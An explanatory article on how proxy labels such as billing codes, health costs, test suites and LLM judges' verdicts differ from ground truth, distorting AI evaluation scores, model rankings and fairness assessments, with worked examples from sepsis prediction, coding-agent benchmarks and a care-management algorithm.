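# Proxy labels and ground truth in evaluating AI systems

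## What proxy labels are and why evaluators use them

A proxy label is a recorded value that an evaluator uses in place of what they want to know, usually because the latter is expensive, slow or impossible to record. Nearly all evaluation of AI systems relies on such labels. Companies score recommender systems by clicks, chatbots by which of two answers a rater prefers, coding models by whether their programs pass a set of tests, and medical models by how well they match hospital records. Such a score measures agreement with the record, so its value as a measure of real performance depends on how well the record matches the facts.

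Hospitals encountered this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, built the model to predict which inpatients would develop sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's own figure was 76%, according to ACDIS's *Roughly 10% discrepancy in software sepsis prediction model, JAMA says*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) cites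 another result from the same study, that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

The disagreement was partly about the label. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis when a billing code for it appeared. They instead combined official surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes, and accepted a code only alongside signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. One of them said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition "based on billing codes alone" was imprecise and had little clinical meaning.

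The target in this case is whether the patient had sepsis, and the billing code is the proxy label. A gold label is the most trusted judgement of the target available for an item, such as a physician's verdict after reading the whole chart. A gold set is a small sample of items with both gold and proxy labels, which lets an evaluator compare the two. Developers sometimes have what Google's machine learning training page *Datasets* calls a direct label. For a model that predicts who owns a bicycle, this would be a column that records bicycle ownership. More often they have something like a record of recent bicycle purchases, which is a good proxy but is wrong when the bicycle was a gift.

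Researchers often call the labels they score a model against "ground truth", but these labels usually represent the best available judgement, and for sepsis there are several. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters and scored the same predictions against three accepted definitions. Under Sepsis-3, which clinical researchers favour, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis and the area under the curve was 0.89. The definition used for US hospital quality reporting gave 1.2% and 0.94, and one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance gave 2.0% and 0.85. The model and patients were the same each time, so these differences come from the label alone.

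Such differences can mislead a reader who compares papers. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (2024), a model built from decision trees outperformed a Cox regression, a standard model of the time until an event, whenever both were tested under the same version of the Sepsis-3 criteria. But the Cox regression scored higher under one version than the tree model did under another. The Sepsis-3 criteria also don't settle whether a given patient has sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) acknowledges that they agree imperfectly with physician review of the chart.

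### Why the true label is missing

Many targets are missing from the data because they take too much time or money to measure. In *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a data scientist at an online mathematics tutoring platform said that trusted test scores existed for only a small fraction of schools, and that more testing would take time from a crowded school calendar. The data scientist's team used pupils' work in an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability, and checked it against the scores they had.

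Evaluators also use proxy labels because the true outcome can take too long to observe. A court that wants to know whether people reoffend within two years has to wait two years. Other targets, such as the toxicity of an online comment, cannot be observed at all, and a moderator can only record that certain people found the comment toxic. Some outcomes exist for only part of the population. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

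These constraints still leave evaluators with choices, and they do not always choose the most valid option. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care, who weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, ease of transfer to other sites and the resources a project would need. Several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance; one used an area under the curve of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead. They compromised more readily on validity, which has no such single measure. One participant set out to predict complications of diabetes, found cardiovascular outcomes hard to predict, and switched to kidney function because it was closer to the available biomarkers. Those biomarkers were also closely related to the definition of the new outcome, so it was unclear whether the model had predicted anything. Fifteen people's accounts of their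 own projects cannot show how common this is, but evaluators have a clear incentive to choose a proxy that is easy to predict, because it makes the model look good.

### From target to score

To get from a target to a published score, somebody chooses a proxy, a person or a machine records its value for each item, and somebody turns the recorded values into a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the early steps in more detail, using a framework from the social sciences. An evaluator starts with a "background concept", the loose bundle of meanings that people attach to a word, and narrows it to an explicit "systematized concept". The evaluator then builds an instrument, such as annotation guidelines or a scoring rule, and takes measurements. For example, to measure how much of a system's output demeans social groups, the evaluator would pick the groups and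 list the linguistic patterns that count, such as equating a group with an animal, before deciding who should annotate the text.

A proxy can fail in two ways that need different fixes. The evaluator may choose the wrong thing to measure, as when a developer uses the cost of care to represent the need for it. More accurate cost records would not fix that. Or the evaluator may choose a suitable proxy but have inaccurate records of it. A diagnosis is a reasonable proxy for disease, but Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, warn that patients may be labeled negative only because they were never tested. Recording practices also change. Bateson, Marwick and colleagues (2023) note in *Performance of bedside tools for predicting infection-related mortality* that the use of sepsis codes in England doubled between 2016/17 and 2017/18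 after new coding guidance. Anyone who tracked sepsis by its codes could have mistaken this for a surge in cases.

Even when the labels are settled, a model's score can depend on how evaluators count its predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest prediction before the onset of sepsis, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately.

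Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, sort problems with labels into five sources of "target variable bias". Their causal diagram has separate variables for the target, its proxy, the recorded facts about a person, the facts that only a human decision-maker sees, and the decision itself. One source of bias, outcome measurement error, is a systematic difference between the target and the proxy. This error can come from choosing the wrong proxy or recording it badly, and it can arise in any evaluation. For instance, managers' reviews may differ systematically from job performance.

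The remaining four sources arise only where a decision affects the outcome:

- Intervention effects: the decision changes what happens next. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may raise their costs and improve their health, so their record does not show what would have happened without the programme. A model that ignores this underestimates the risk of the people whom treatment helps most.
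- Selective labels: the outcome appears under only one of the possible decisions. Courts see re-arrests only among defendants they release.
- Selection bias: past decision-makers did not choose at random, so the people with labels differ from the people without. One of the data scientists in the 2025 interviews abandoned a model for coeliac disease on these grounds. Only patients who already looked ill to a physician had test results, and the clinic meant to use the model on everyone.
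- Confounding: something outside the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. If physicians decide on treatment partly from an electrocardiogram that never enters the dataset, an analyst cannot fully adjust for the difference between treated and untreated patients.

Grading a chatbot's answer does not change whether the answer is correct, so evaluators of language models mostly face measurement error. Recommender systems are exposed to all five, because users can click only on what the system shows them.

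The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, helps separate bad prediction from bad labels. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns remain. Few researchers in their field seem to have done this, since 66 of 72 experiments on people making decisions with AI support treated the proxy and the target as the same thing.

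Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the phenomenon its makers intend it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined construct validity in 445 papers, published between 2018 and 2024, that introduced language model benchmarks. Twenty-nine reviewers traced each benchmark from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a short written answer and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Most papers (78.2%) defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% used LLM judges (large language models that grade other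 systems' outputs) and 13.0% used human ratings. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

A paper can offer evidence of validity and still be wrong about its benchmark. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined scores instead of documentation. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models alike. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly, which may reflect poor measurement or may mean that a word like "bias" covers several things. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. In a subset of benchmarks, both using an LLM judge predicted similar rankings better than sharing a concept did. The clearest case is BBQ, a set of questions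 about social bias. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly, and accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks.

### Counting a proxy's errors

An evaluator can use a gold set to measure how often a proxy is wrong. Bateson and colleagues did this for sepsis codes at a Scottish hospital. A nurse read the full notes of 958 admissions, and a specialist in infectious diseases judged the doubtful infections. The team then compared the results with the codes the hospital had assigned at discharge.

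| | Sepsis in the notes | No sepsis in the notes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sepsis code | 27 | 15 | 42 |
| No sepsis code | 320 | 596 | 916 |
| Total | 347 | 611 | 958 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the proxy marks positive, here 27 of 347, or 7.8%. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it marks negative, here 596 of 611, or 97.5%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.05. It equals the difference between how often the code appears in patients with sepsis (7.8%) and in those without it (2.5%). J is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for one that carries no information.

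Plain agreement is a poor substitute for J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The sepsis code matched the notes in 65.0% of admissions, and a broader proxy, any code for infection, matched them in 66.7%. The infection code had a sensitivity of 65.1% and a specificity of 67.6%, for a J of 0.33. But almost all of the sepsis code's agreement came from patients who had neither sepsis nor the code.

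The gold labels relied partly on estimates and assumptions. The definition of sepsis requires a blood gas measurement that was missing for 86.7% of the patients with infection, so the team used an estimate based on oxygen saturation instead. They treated most other missing values as normal. They also over-sampled patients likely to have an infection, so the 36.2% sepsis rate in the table is not the hospital's rate.

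Errors distort an average less when they cancel out, as random errors tend to do. If raters independently score essays a point too high as often as a point too low, the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of essays, so a hundred times as many essays cut it to about a tenth. Bias is the error that stays in the average however many labels evaluators collect. Mistakes in yes-or-no labels cancel in the total only if there are as many false positives as false negatives. The table has 15 of one and 320 of the other, so the 4.4% sepsis rate calculated from the codes is wrong, and a million more coded admissions would only make that wrong figure more precise. Guerdan and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction when they compare the reliability of a measure to statistical variance and its validity to bias.

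Bias can also push different statistics in opposite directions. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, hospital codes identified 34.4% of the severe sepsis cases that chart reviewers found. Compared with chart review, the codes gave a lower incidence (1.4% against 3.3%) but a higher hospital mortality (41.9% against 27.8%). Coders probably identified the sickest patients more often, which fits the finding that codes were more accurate for patients in intensive care. This is an example of differential error, in which the error rate depends on the group, the type of item or the system under evaluation.

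### The main proxies

The table lists the proxies that evaluators of AI systems use most, with the typical error of each. These errors arise even when nobody is trying to raise the score. Optimising against a proxy adds others, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

| Proxy label | Target | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Billing or diagnosis code | Whether the patient had the disease | Omits cases that nobody tested for or coded |
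| Cost of care | Health need | Too low for people with poor access to care |
| Arrest | Offence | Varies with policing as well as offending |
| Click | Benefit to the user | Reflects curiosity as well as benefit |
| Surrogate, an outcome measured early | An outcome that arrives later | An early gain may not last |
| Rater's preference | Quality of an answer | Raters reward style and disagree with one another |
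| Answer key | Correctness of an answer | Wrong entries, and right answers in an unexpected form |
| Test suite | Whether a program works | Faulty programs pass where tests are missing |
| LLM judge's verdict | A careful human's verdict | Systematic preference for certain styles or systems |

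## How proxy error changes a measured score

Suppose an evaluator runs an automatic checker over a model's answers and reports the share that pass. This share includes the correct answers that the checker recognises and the wrong answers that it fails to catch. Let θ be the model's true accuracy, q1 the checker's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. Correct answers add θ × q1 to the score and wrong answers add (1 − θ) × (1 − q0), so the measured pass rate is

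p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Epidemiologists have used this equation for decades to study how imperfect tests distort estimates of a disease's prevalence. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to LLM judges. For the Scottish hospital's sepsis codes, it gives 0.362 × 0.078 + 0.638 × 0.025 = 4.4%, the rate calculated from the codes.

The equation is easier to use in the form p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, where J = q1 + q0 − 1 is Youden's J. A model that gets everything wrong scores 1 − q0, and each point of true accuracy adds J points to the score.

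### Equal error rates shrink differences

A checker with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a J of 0.6. It gives a model with a true accuracy of 80% a score of 0.72 + 0.06, or 78%, and a model at 60% a score of 0.54 + 0.12, or 66%. The measured gap is 12 points, which is J times the true gap of 20. The score is right only for a model at 75%, where the false positives and false negatives cancel. Weaker models score too high and stronger ones too low, and a perfect model scores 90%.

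The better model still scores higher, as it always will if J is positive and the same for both, but the smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. An evaluator who tests two models on separate random samples of questions needs roughly 1/J² times as many questions to detect it, which here is nearly three times as many. Anyone who knows q1 and q0 can invert the equation to recover θ.

Even a poor proxy can rank systems correctly if its errors are unrelated to the systems. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They scored models against labels that were correct only 60% of the time and were otherwise a random wrong option. The models kept almost exactly their true ranks. With four options per question, a wrong answer matches one of these labels about 13% of the time, so J is about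 0.47, and gaps between models shrink by more than half but do not reverse.

Some items are harder to grade than others, and the average J can then understate the shrinkage. A task that both systems solve or both fail gives little evidence about which is better, so the checker's J on the remaining tasks matters most. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, examined 1,106 expert-labeled attempts at web tasks by four AI agents. J was 0.55 on tasks that only one of the two agents being compared had solved, and 0.67 on the others. Failed attempts passed the check 21.8% of the time when the other agent had succeeded, and 13.0% when both had failed. Mistakes in the expert labels may explain some of this difference, because they are more likely to turn up where two agents seem to have different results.

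### Unequal error rates can reverse the order

Suppose that a judge recognises 90% of correct answers from each of two models, but catches 90% of model A's wrong answers (a specificity of 0.9) and only 60% of model B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. If A has a true accuracy of 70%, it scores 0.63 + 0.03, or 66%. If B has a true accuracy of 65%, it scores 0.585 + 0.14, or 72.5%. B therefore scores 6.5 points higher than A, although its true accuracy is 5 points lower.

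Li separates the effects of shrinkage and differential error, using a method that epidemiologists developed from the 1950s onwards. Model A's J is 0.8, which shrinks its five-point lead to four. Model B's wrong answers pass 30 percentage points more often than A's, and 35% of B's answers are wrong, so B gains 10.5 undeserved points. That is more than A's remaining lead, so the order reverses. It would have reversed even if model B's specificity had been 0.78. The closer two systems are in true accuracy, the smaller the difference in error rates needed to reverse their order.

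*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice benchmark. Two LLM judges read the reasoning of two small models, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. The table gives the results for one judge, Mistral Large.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
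|---|---:|---:|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Judge's J | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Judged accuracy | 69.9% | 82.6% |

Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen, but the first judge put it 12.7 points behind, mainly because the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so a reader who saw only the judged scores would have confidently picked the wrong model. Hiding the final answer makes grading harder, so judges may do better on ordinary tasks.

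Errors can also cancel by luck. On Fiedler's law questions, Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points, giving 72.3% and 69.8% instead of 33.4% and 30.8%. Yet the judged gap of 2.5 points was very close to the true gap of 2.6. J was below 0.2 for both models, so if the judge's error rates had been the same for each, the measured gap would have shrunk to about half a point. An evaluator who checked only this gap would have wrongly concluded that the judge was accurate.

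#### Evidence from coding agents

The same judge can have different error rates for old and new versions of a system. Li tested this with 35 configurations of one coding agent, most of them running different language models, on 250 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark runs a project's tests to decide whether the agent's patch, its proposed change to the code, fixes the issue. Three LLM judges saw only the issue and the patch. GPT-6 Sol passed 40% of the median agent's faulty patches, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each passed about 66%.

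These rates rose with the agent's ability. On the same issues, judges accepted faulty patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Across 20 version changes, differential error added an average of 6.8 points to the newer version's measured gain. Shrinkage offset about four of those points, so the judges overstated the average gain by 2.8 points.

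Some individual errors were larger. Changes to the settings and supporting software for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the share of issues solved by 0.4 points according to the tests, but raised it by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two judges. In 8 of 60 comparisons, a judge's scores showed a statistically significant improvement but the test results did not. The judges ranked the 35 agents in broadly the same order as the tests, and no judge's scores showed a significant loss where the tests showed a significant gain. So these judges could separate strong agents from weak ones, but they were unreliable for deciding whether a small upgrade had helped. The tests are imperfect too, and some patches that Li counted as faulty may have worked.

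Li also found that one judge reversed a nine-point gap between customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's own scoring does not count. Whether this is an error depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If following procedure is part of good service, the benchmark's score may be the worse proxy.

### Models that repeat the mistakes in their labels

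A model gains the most undeserved credit when it makes the same mistakes as the labels. For a classifier that answers yes or no, let a be its true accuracy, e the share of labels that are wrong, and c the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. The model matches the label when both are right (a − e + c of the items) or both are wrong (c of the items), so its measured accuracy is a − e + 2c. The table applies this formula to four models when 10% of labels are wrong.

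| Model | True accuracy | Model and label both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Makes mistakes independently of the labels | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Copies half the label errors, otherwise right | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Copies every label error, otherwise right | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The least accurate model gets a perfect measured score, while the model with perfect true accuracy ranks third. Two of the models have the same true accuracy, but their measured scores differ by nine points because only one model's errors match those in the labels.

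Models trained on a proxy tend to copy its errors because training pushes them to predict the label whether or not it is right. They won't repeat random errors on new data, such as a tired annotator pressing the wrong key, because nothing in the item predicts them. But if a hospital often fails to code sepsis in surgical patients, a model trained on its codes will learn to predict a low risk of sepsis for those patients, and the codes in the test data will seem to confirm the prediction.

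Developers usually test a model on data held out from training, but this does not reveal systematic label errors when the same process produced all the labels. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns that high accuracy on such a test set may mean that the model has learned to fit those errors very well. Finding them requires labels from a different source, such as a physician's review of patients' charts.

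#### When one model's answers are the labels

Evaluators face the same problem when they use one model's answers as the answer key for another. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can completely reverse a ranking. Their proof concerns yes-or-no questions and a group of models that are all strictly better than the one supplying the key, meaning they are right whenever the key is right. When one of these models makes a mistake, the key is also wrong, and since there are only two possible answers, they match and the model gets credit. The model loses credit only when it is right and the key is wrong. Its measured accuracy therefore equals the key's accuracy plus the model's true error rate. With a key that is 80% accurate, a model with 85% true accuracy scores 95%, while a model with 95% true accuracy scores 85%.

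Few models are strictly better than others on every question, but Dorner and colleagues cite research that found better classifiers mostly come close. To illustrate the effect on MMLU, they used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as the key. They created fictitious models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's mistakes, which made each new model strictly better than Claude. GPT-4's labels heavily distorted the ranking. In a more realistic test, they used Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to score the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. The order changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

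*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar penalty for strong models. Each judge understated the accuracy of models more accurate than itself, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself. The results also suggested that judges can favour models from their own family. The paper recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades.

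Li's coding judges, by contrast, gave strong agents too much credit. The difference may come from how the judges worked. A judge that compares each answer with one it wrote itself marks a better answer wrong, whereas a judge that looks for faults in a patch may miss the subtler faults of a skilled agent. Evaluators therefore can't assume that judge error always favours weaker systems or always favours stronger ones.

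Adding more judges may not reveal the mistakes they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic grader. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Shared training, unstated grading conventions, or disagreement among the human raters could explain this, and the data could not separate these causes. Whatever the cause, two automatic judges that agree provide less evidence than two independent ones would.

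### Why high agreement is not enough

Evaluators often justify an LLM judge by how frequently it agrees with experts. Dorner and colleagues show that high agreement guarantees little about the accuracy of the measured score. If a judge agrees with the gold labels on a share r of items, it mislabels the remaining 1 − r. The score is too high by 1 − r if all the errors are false positives and too low by 1 − r if they are all false negatives. With 90% agreement for both models, a model with a true score of 80% could be scored at 70%, while a model with a true score of 65% is scored at 75%.

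Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only when the true gap exceeds 2(1 − r). For MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark on which judges agreed with experts 85% of the time, the gap must exceed 30 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99% for every model. Real errors are seldom this one-sided, so most rankings will be more reliable than this guarantee implies. But Fiedler's biology judges understated Gemma's accuracy and overstated Qwen's.

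A judge can agree with the truth often and still give no information about which answers are correct. Suppose a judge approves 90% of answers at random, and the model's true accuracy is 90%. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and reports the correct score. But it would also report 90% for a model that got everything wrong, because its J is 0. High agreement doesn't guarantee large savings in gold labels either. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number needed by at most half.

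Their results on MMLU show that accuracy is a poor predictor of whether labels will rank models correctly. Labels with 60% accuracy and random errors preserved the models' order, while GPT-4's answers, with 84% accuracy, did not. To compare systems, an evaluator needs to know whether the proxy's sensitivity and specificity are the same for each one, which a single agreement rate cannot show.

### When error rates differ between groups

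The equation also applies to groups of people. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and medical records identify 90% of cases in group A but only 60% in group B, whose members see doctors less often. If specificity is 0.95 in both groups, the recorded rates are 22% in group A and 16% in group B. A model that correctly gives the two groups the same average risk appears to overestimate the risk in group B.

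Differential error can also hide a model's underestimate of one group's risk. If the disease affects 30% of group B, the recorded rate is 21.5%, almost the same as group A's 22%. A model that predicts an average risk of 22% for both groups will look accurate and fair, although it underestimates group B's true risk by more than a quarter.

The groups may differ in treatment instead of demographics. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, studied the cost of care as a proxy for medical need among patients who were or were not enrolled in a care programme. The proxy's false positive rate was 0.64 for enrolled patients and 0.37 for the others, and its false negative rates were 0.13 and 0.39. Closer supervision would explain this pattern, since it raises costs even for patients with little need. J is almost the same for both groups, at 0.23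 and 0.24, but if 30% of each group had high need, the proxy would label 71% of enrolled patients and 44% of the others as high-need. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because similar values of J do not rule out differential error.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out what an evaluator can infer about fairness from a proxy. Their fairness criterion is sufficiency, which requires people with the same risk score to have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. Whether a proxy is biased depends partly on its causal relation to the target:

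- If the target causes the proxy, as when a disease leads to a diagnosis, the proxy is unbiased if it does not depend on group among people with the same true outcome. In the example above, the records fail this test because sick patients in group B are less likely to have a diagnosis.
- If the proxy causes the target, as an early outcome may lead to a later one, the proxy is unbiased if the target does not depend on group among people with the same value of the proxy.

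The table gives the conclusions that follow for a model's fairness on the target.

| Proxy | Model is fair on the proxy | Model is unfair on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, caused by the target | Probably fair, but noise may hide a gap | Unfair |
| Unbiased, causes the target | Fair | Probably unfair |
| Biased | Probably unfair | No firm conclusion |

The entries with "probably" need further assumptions, chiefly that separate effects do not cancel. The most surprising of these entries is that fairness on a biased proxy is a warning sign of unfairness on the target. If records miss more disease in group B than in group A, a model can match the records in both groups only by giving group B scores that are too low. In simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues, models trained on a biased proxy met the fairness criterion on that proxy but violated it on the target. Models trained on the target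 met the criterion there but appeared unfair when scored against the proxy.

Reducing a gap measured with a proxy can widen the real one. Mhasawade and colleagues trained models to predict health costs on a synthetic dataset that mimics records from a US care-management programme. They treated cost as a biased proxy for health and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one. When a model had no access to patients' race, White patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same risk score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race as an input nearly removed the gap in costs but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

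This result assumes that the count of chronic conditions is unbiased. People with poor access to care may also have more undiagnosed conditions, so the real gap in health could be larger than the measured one. Mhasawade and colleagues need at least one unbiased proxy to identify a biased one, and they do not resolve how to identify a biased proxy without one.

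## Costs, billing codes and arrests as labels

Insurers, hospitals and police forces keep records to pay bills, run services and process cases. Developers use these records as labels because they already cover millions of people. But whether an event gets recorded depends on much more than whether it happened.

### How an administrative record comes to exist

An administrative record usually takes three steps to create. First, a person seeks help from an institution, or an official stops them. An official then acts, for instance by ordering a test or making an arrest. Finally, somebody codes the event for payment or procedure. The table gives examples of what each step leaves out.

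| Step | Cost of care | Sepsis code | Arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Sick people who do not see a doctor | Patients who never reach a hospital | Offences that nobody sees or reports |
| Official action | Treatment that a doctor does not order | Cases that clinicians do not recognise | Offenders whom police do not find or arrest |
| Coding | Care that nobody bills for | Cases that coders miss | Arrests in another jurisdiction's database |

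The losses at each step multiply. Suppose that in group A, 90% of people with a disease see a doctor, doctors diagnose 80% of those, and coders record 80% of the diagnoses. The code then has a sensitivity of 58%. If in group B 75% see a doctor, doctors diagnose 70% of those, and coders again record 80% of the diagnoses, the sensitivity is 42%. An audit of the coders would find no difference between the groups, although the record has the differential error described in the previous section.

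Each step can also change over time. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* describes evidence that US clinicians began to diagnose and code sepsis more diligently as awareness grew and payment rules rewarded codes for more severe illness.

### Cost as a label for health need

The best-known failure of an administrative label concerns a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores and inputs and the patients' later outcomes, which outside researchers rarely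 see together.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and health systems treated this prediction as a score for health need. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme. Doctors received information about those above the 55th percentile and decided whether the programme would help them.

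The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores for calibration by race, once with cost as the outcome and once with health. Calibration by race amounts to the sufficiency criterion from the previous section.

| Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
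| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At every level of risk the algorithm assigned, Black and White patients had roughly the same spending the next year, so an evaluator who tested for racial bias with the developer's own label, cost, would have found almost none. A Society of Actuaries review of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, also measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

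The same scores understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. A count of conditions depends on diagnoses, which are themselves administrative records, so the team also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier clinical research that the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

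Both results hold because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Spending on Black patients was lower for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicts cost accurately must therefore score a Black patient lower than an equally sick White patient, so a better model of cost would not have removed the bias.

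Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work even when they have insurance. Some Black patients trust the health system less, and doctors may treat them differently. In one trial the paper cites, Black patients randomly assigned a Black doctor took up more preventive care. The hospital's data could not show how much each reason contributed.

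#### From 17.7% to 46.5%

The team simulated a fairer ranking to estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had missed. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, the two swapped places, and the team repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

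No real algorithm could be expected to reach that figure, because the simulation used the patients' actual health in the year that the scores were meant to predict, which nobody knows in advance. A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve by changing the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, without race as an input. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

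| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found patients with high costs and poor health, and a developer could have defended any of them on accuracy. But the share of Black patients among those found was nearly twice as high for the model trained on chronic conditions as for the model trained on total cost. These two models captured similar shares of avoidable costs, the spending that a care programme can hope to prevent (18.2% and 18.7% respectively).

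Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. (Chicago Booth's summary of the study gives 86%, which does not match these counts.)

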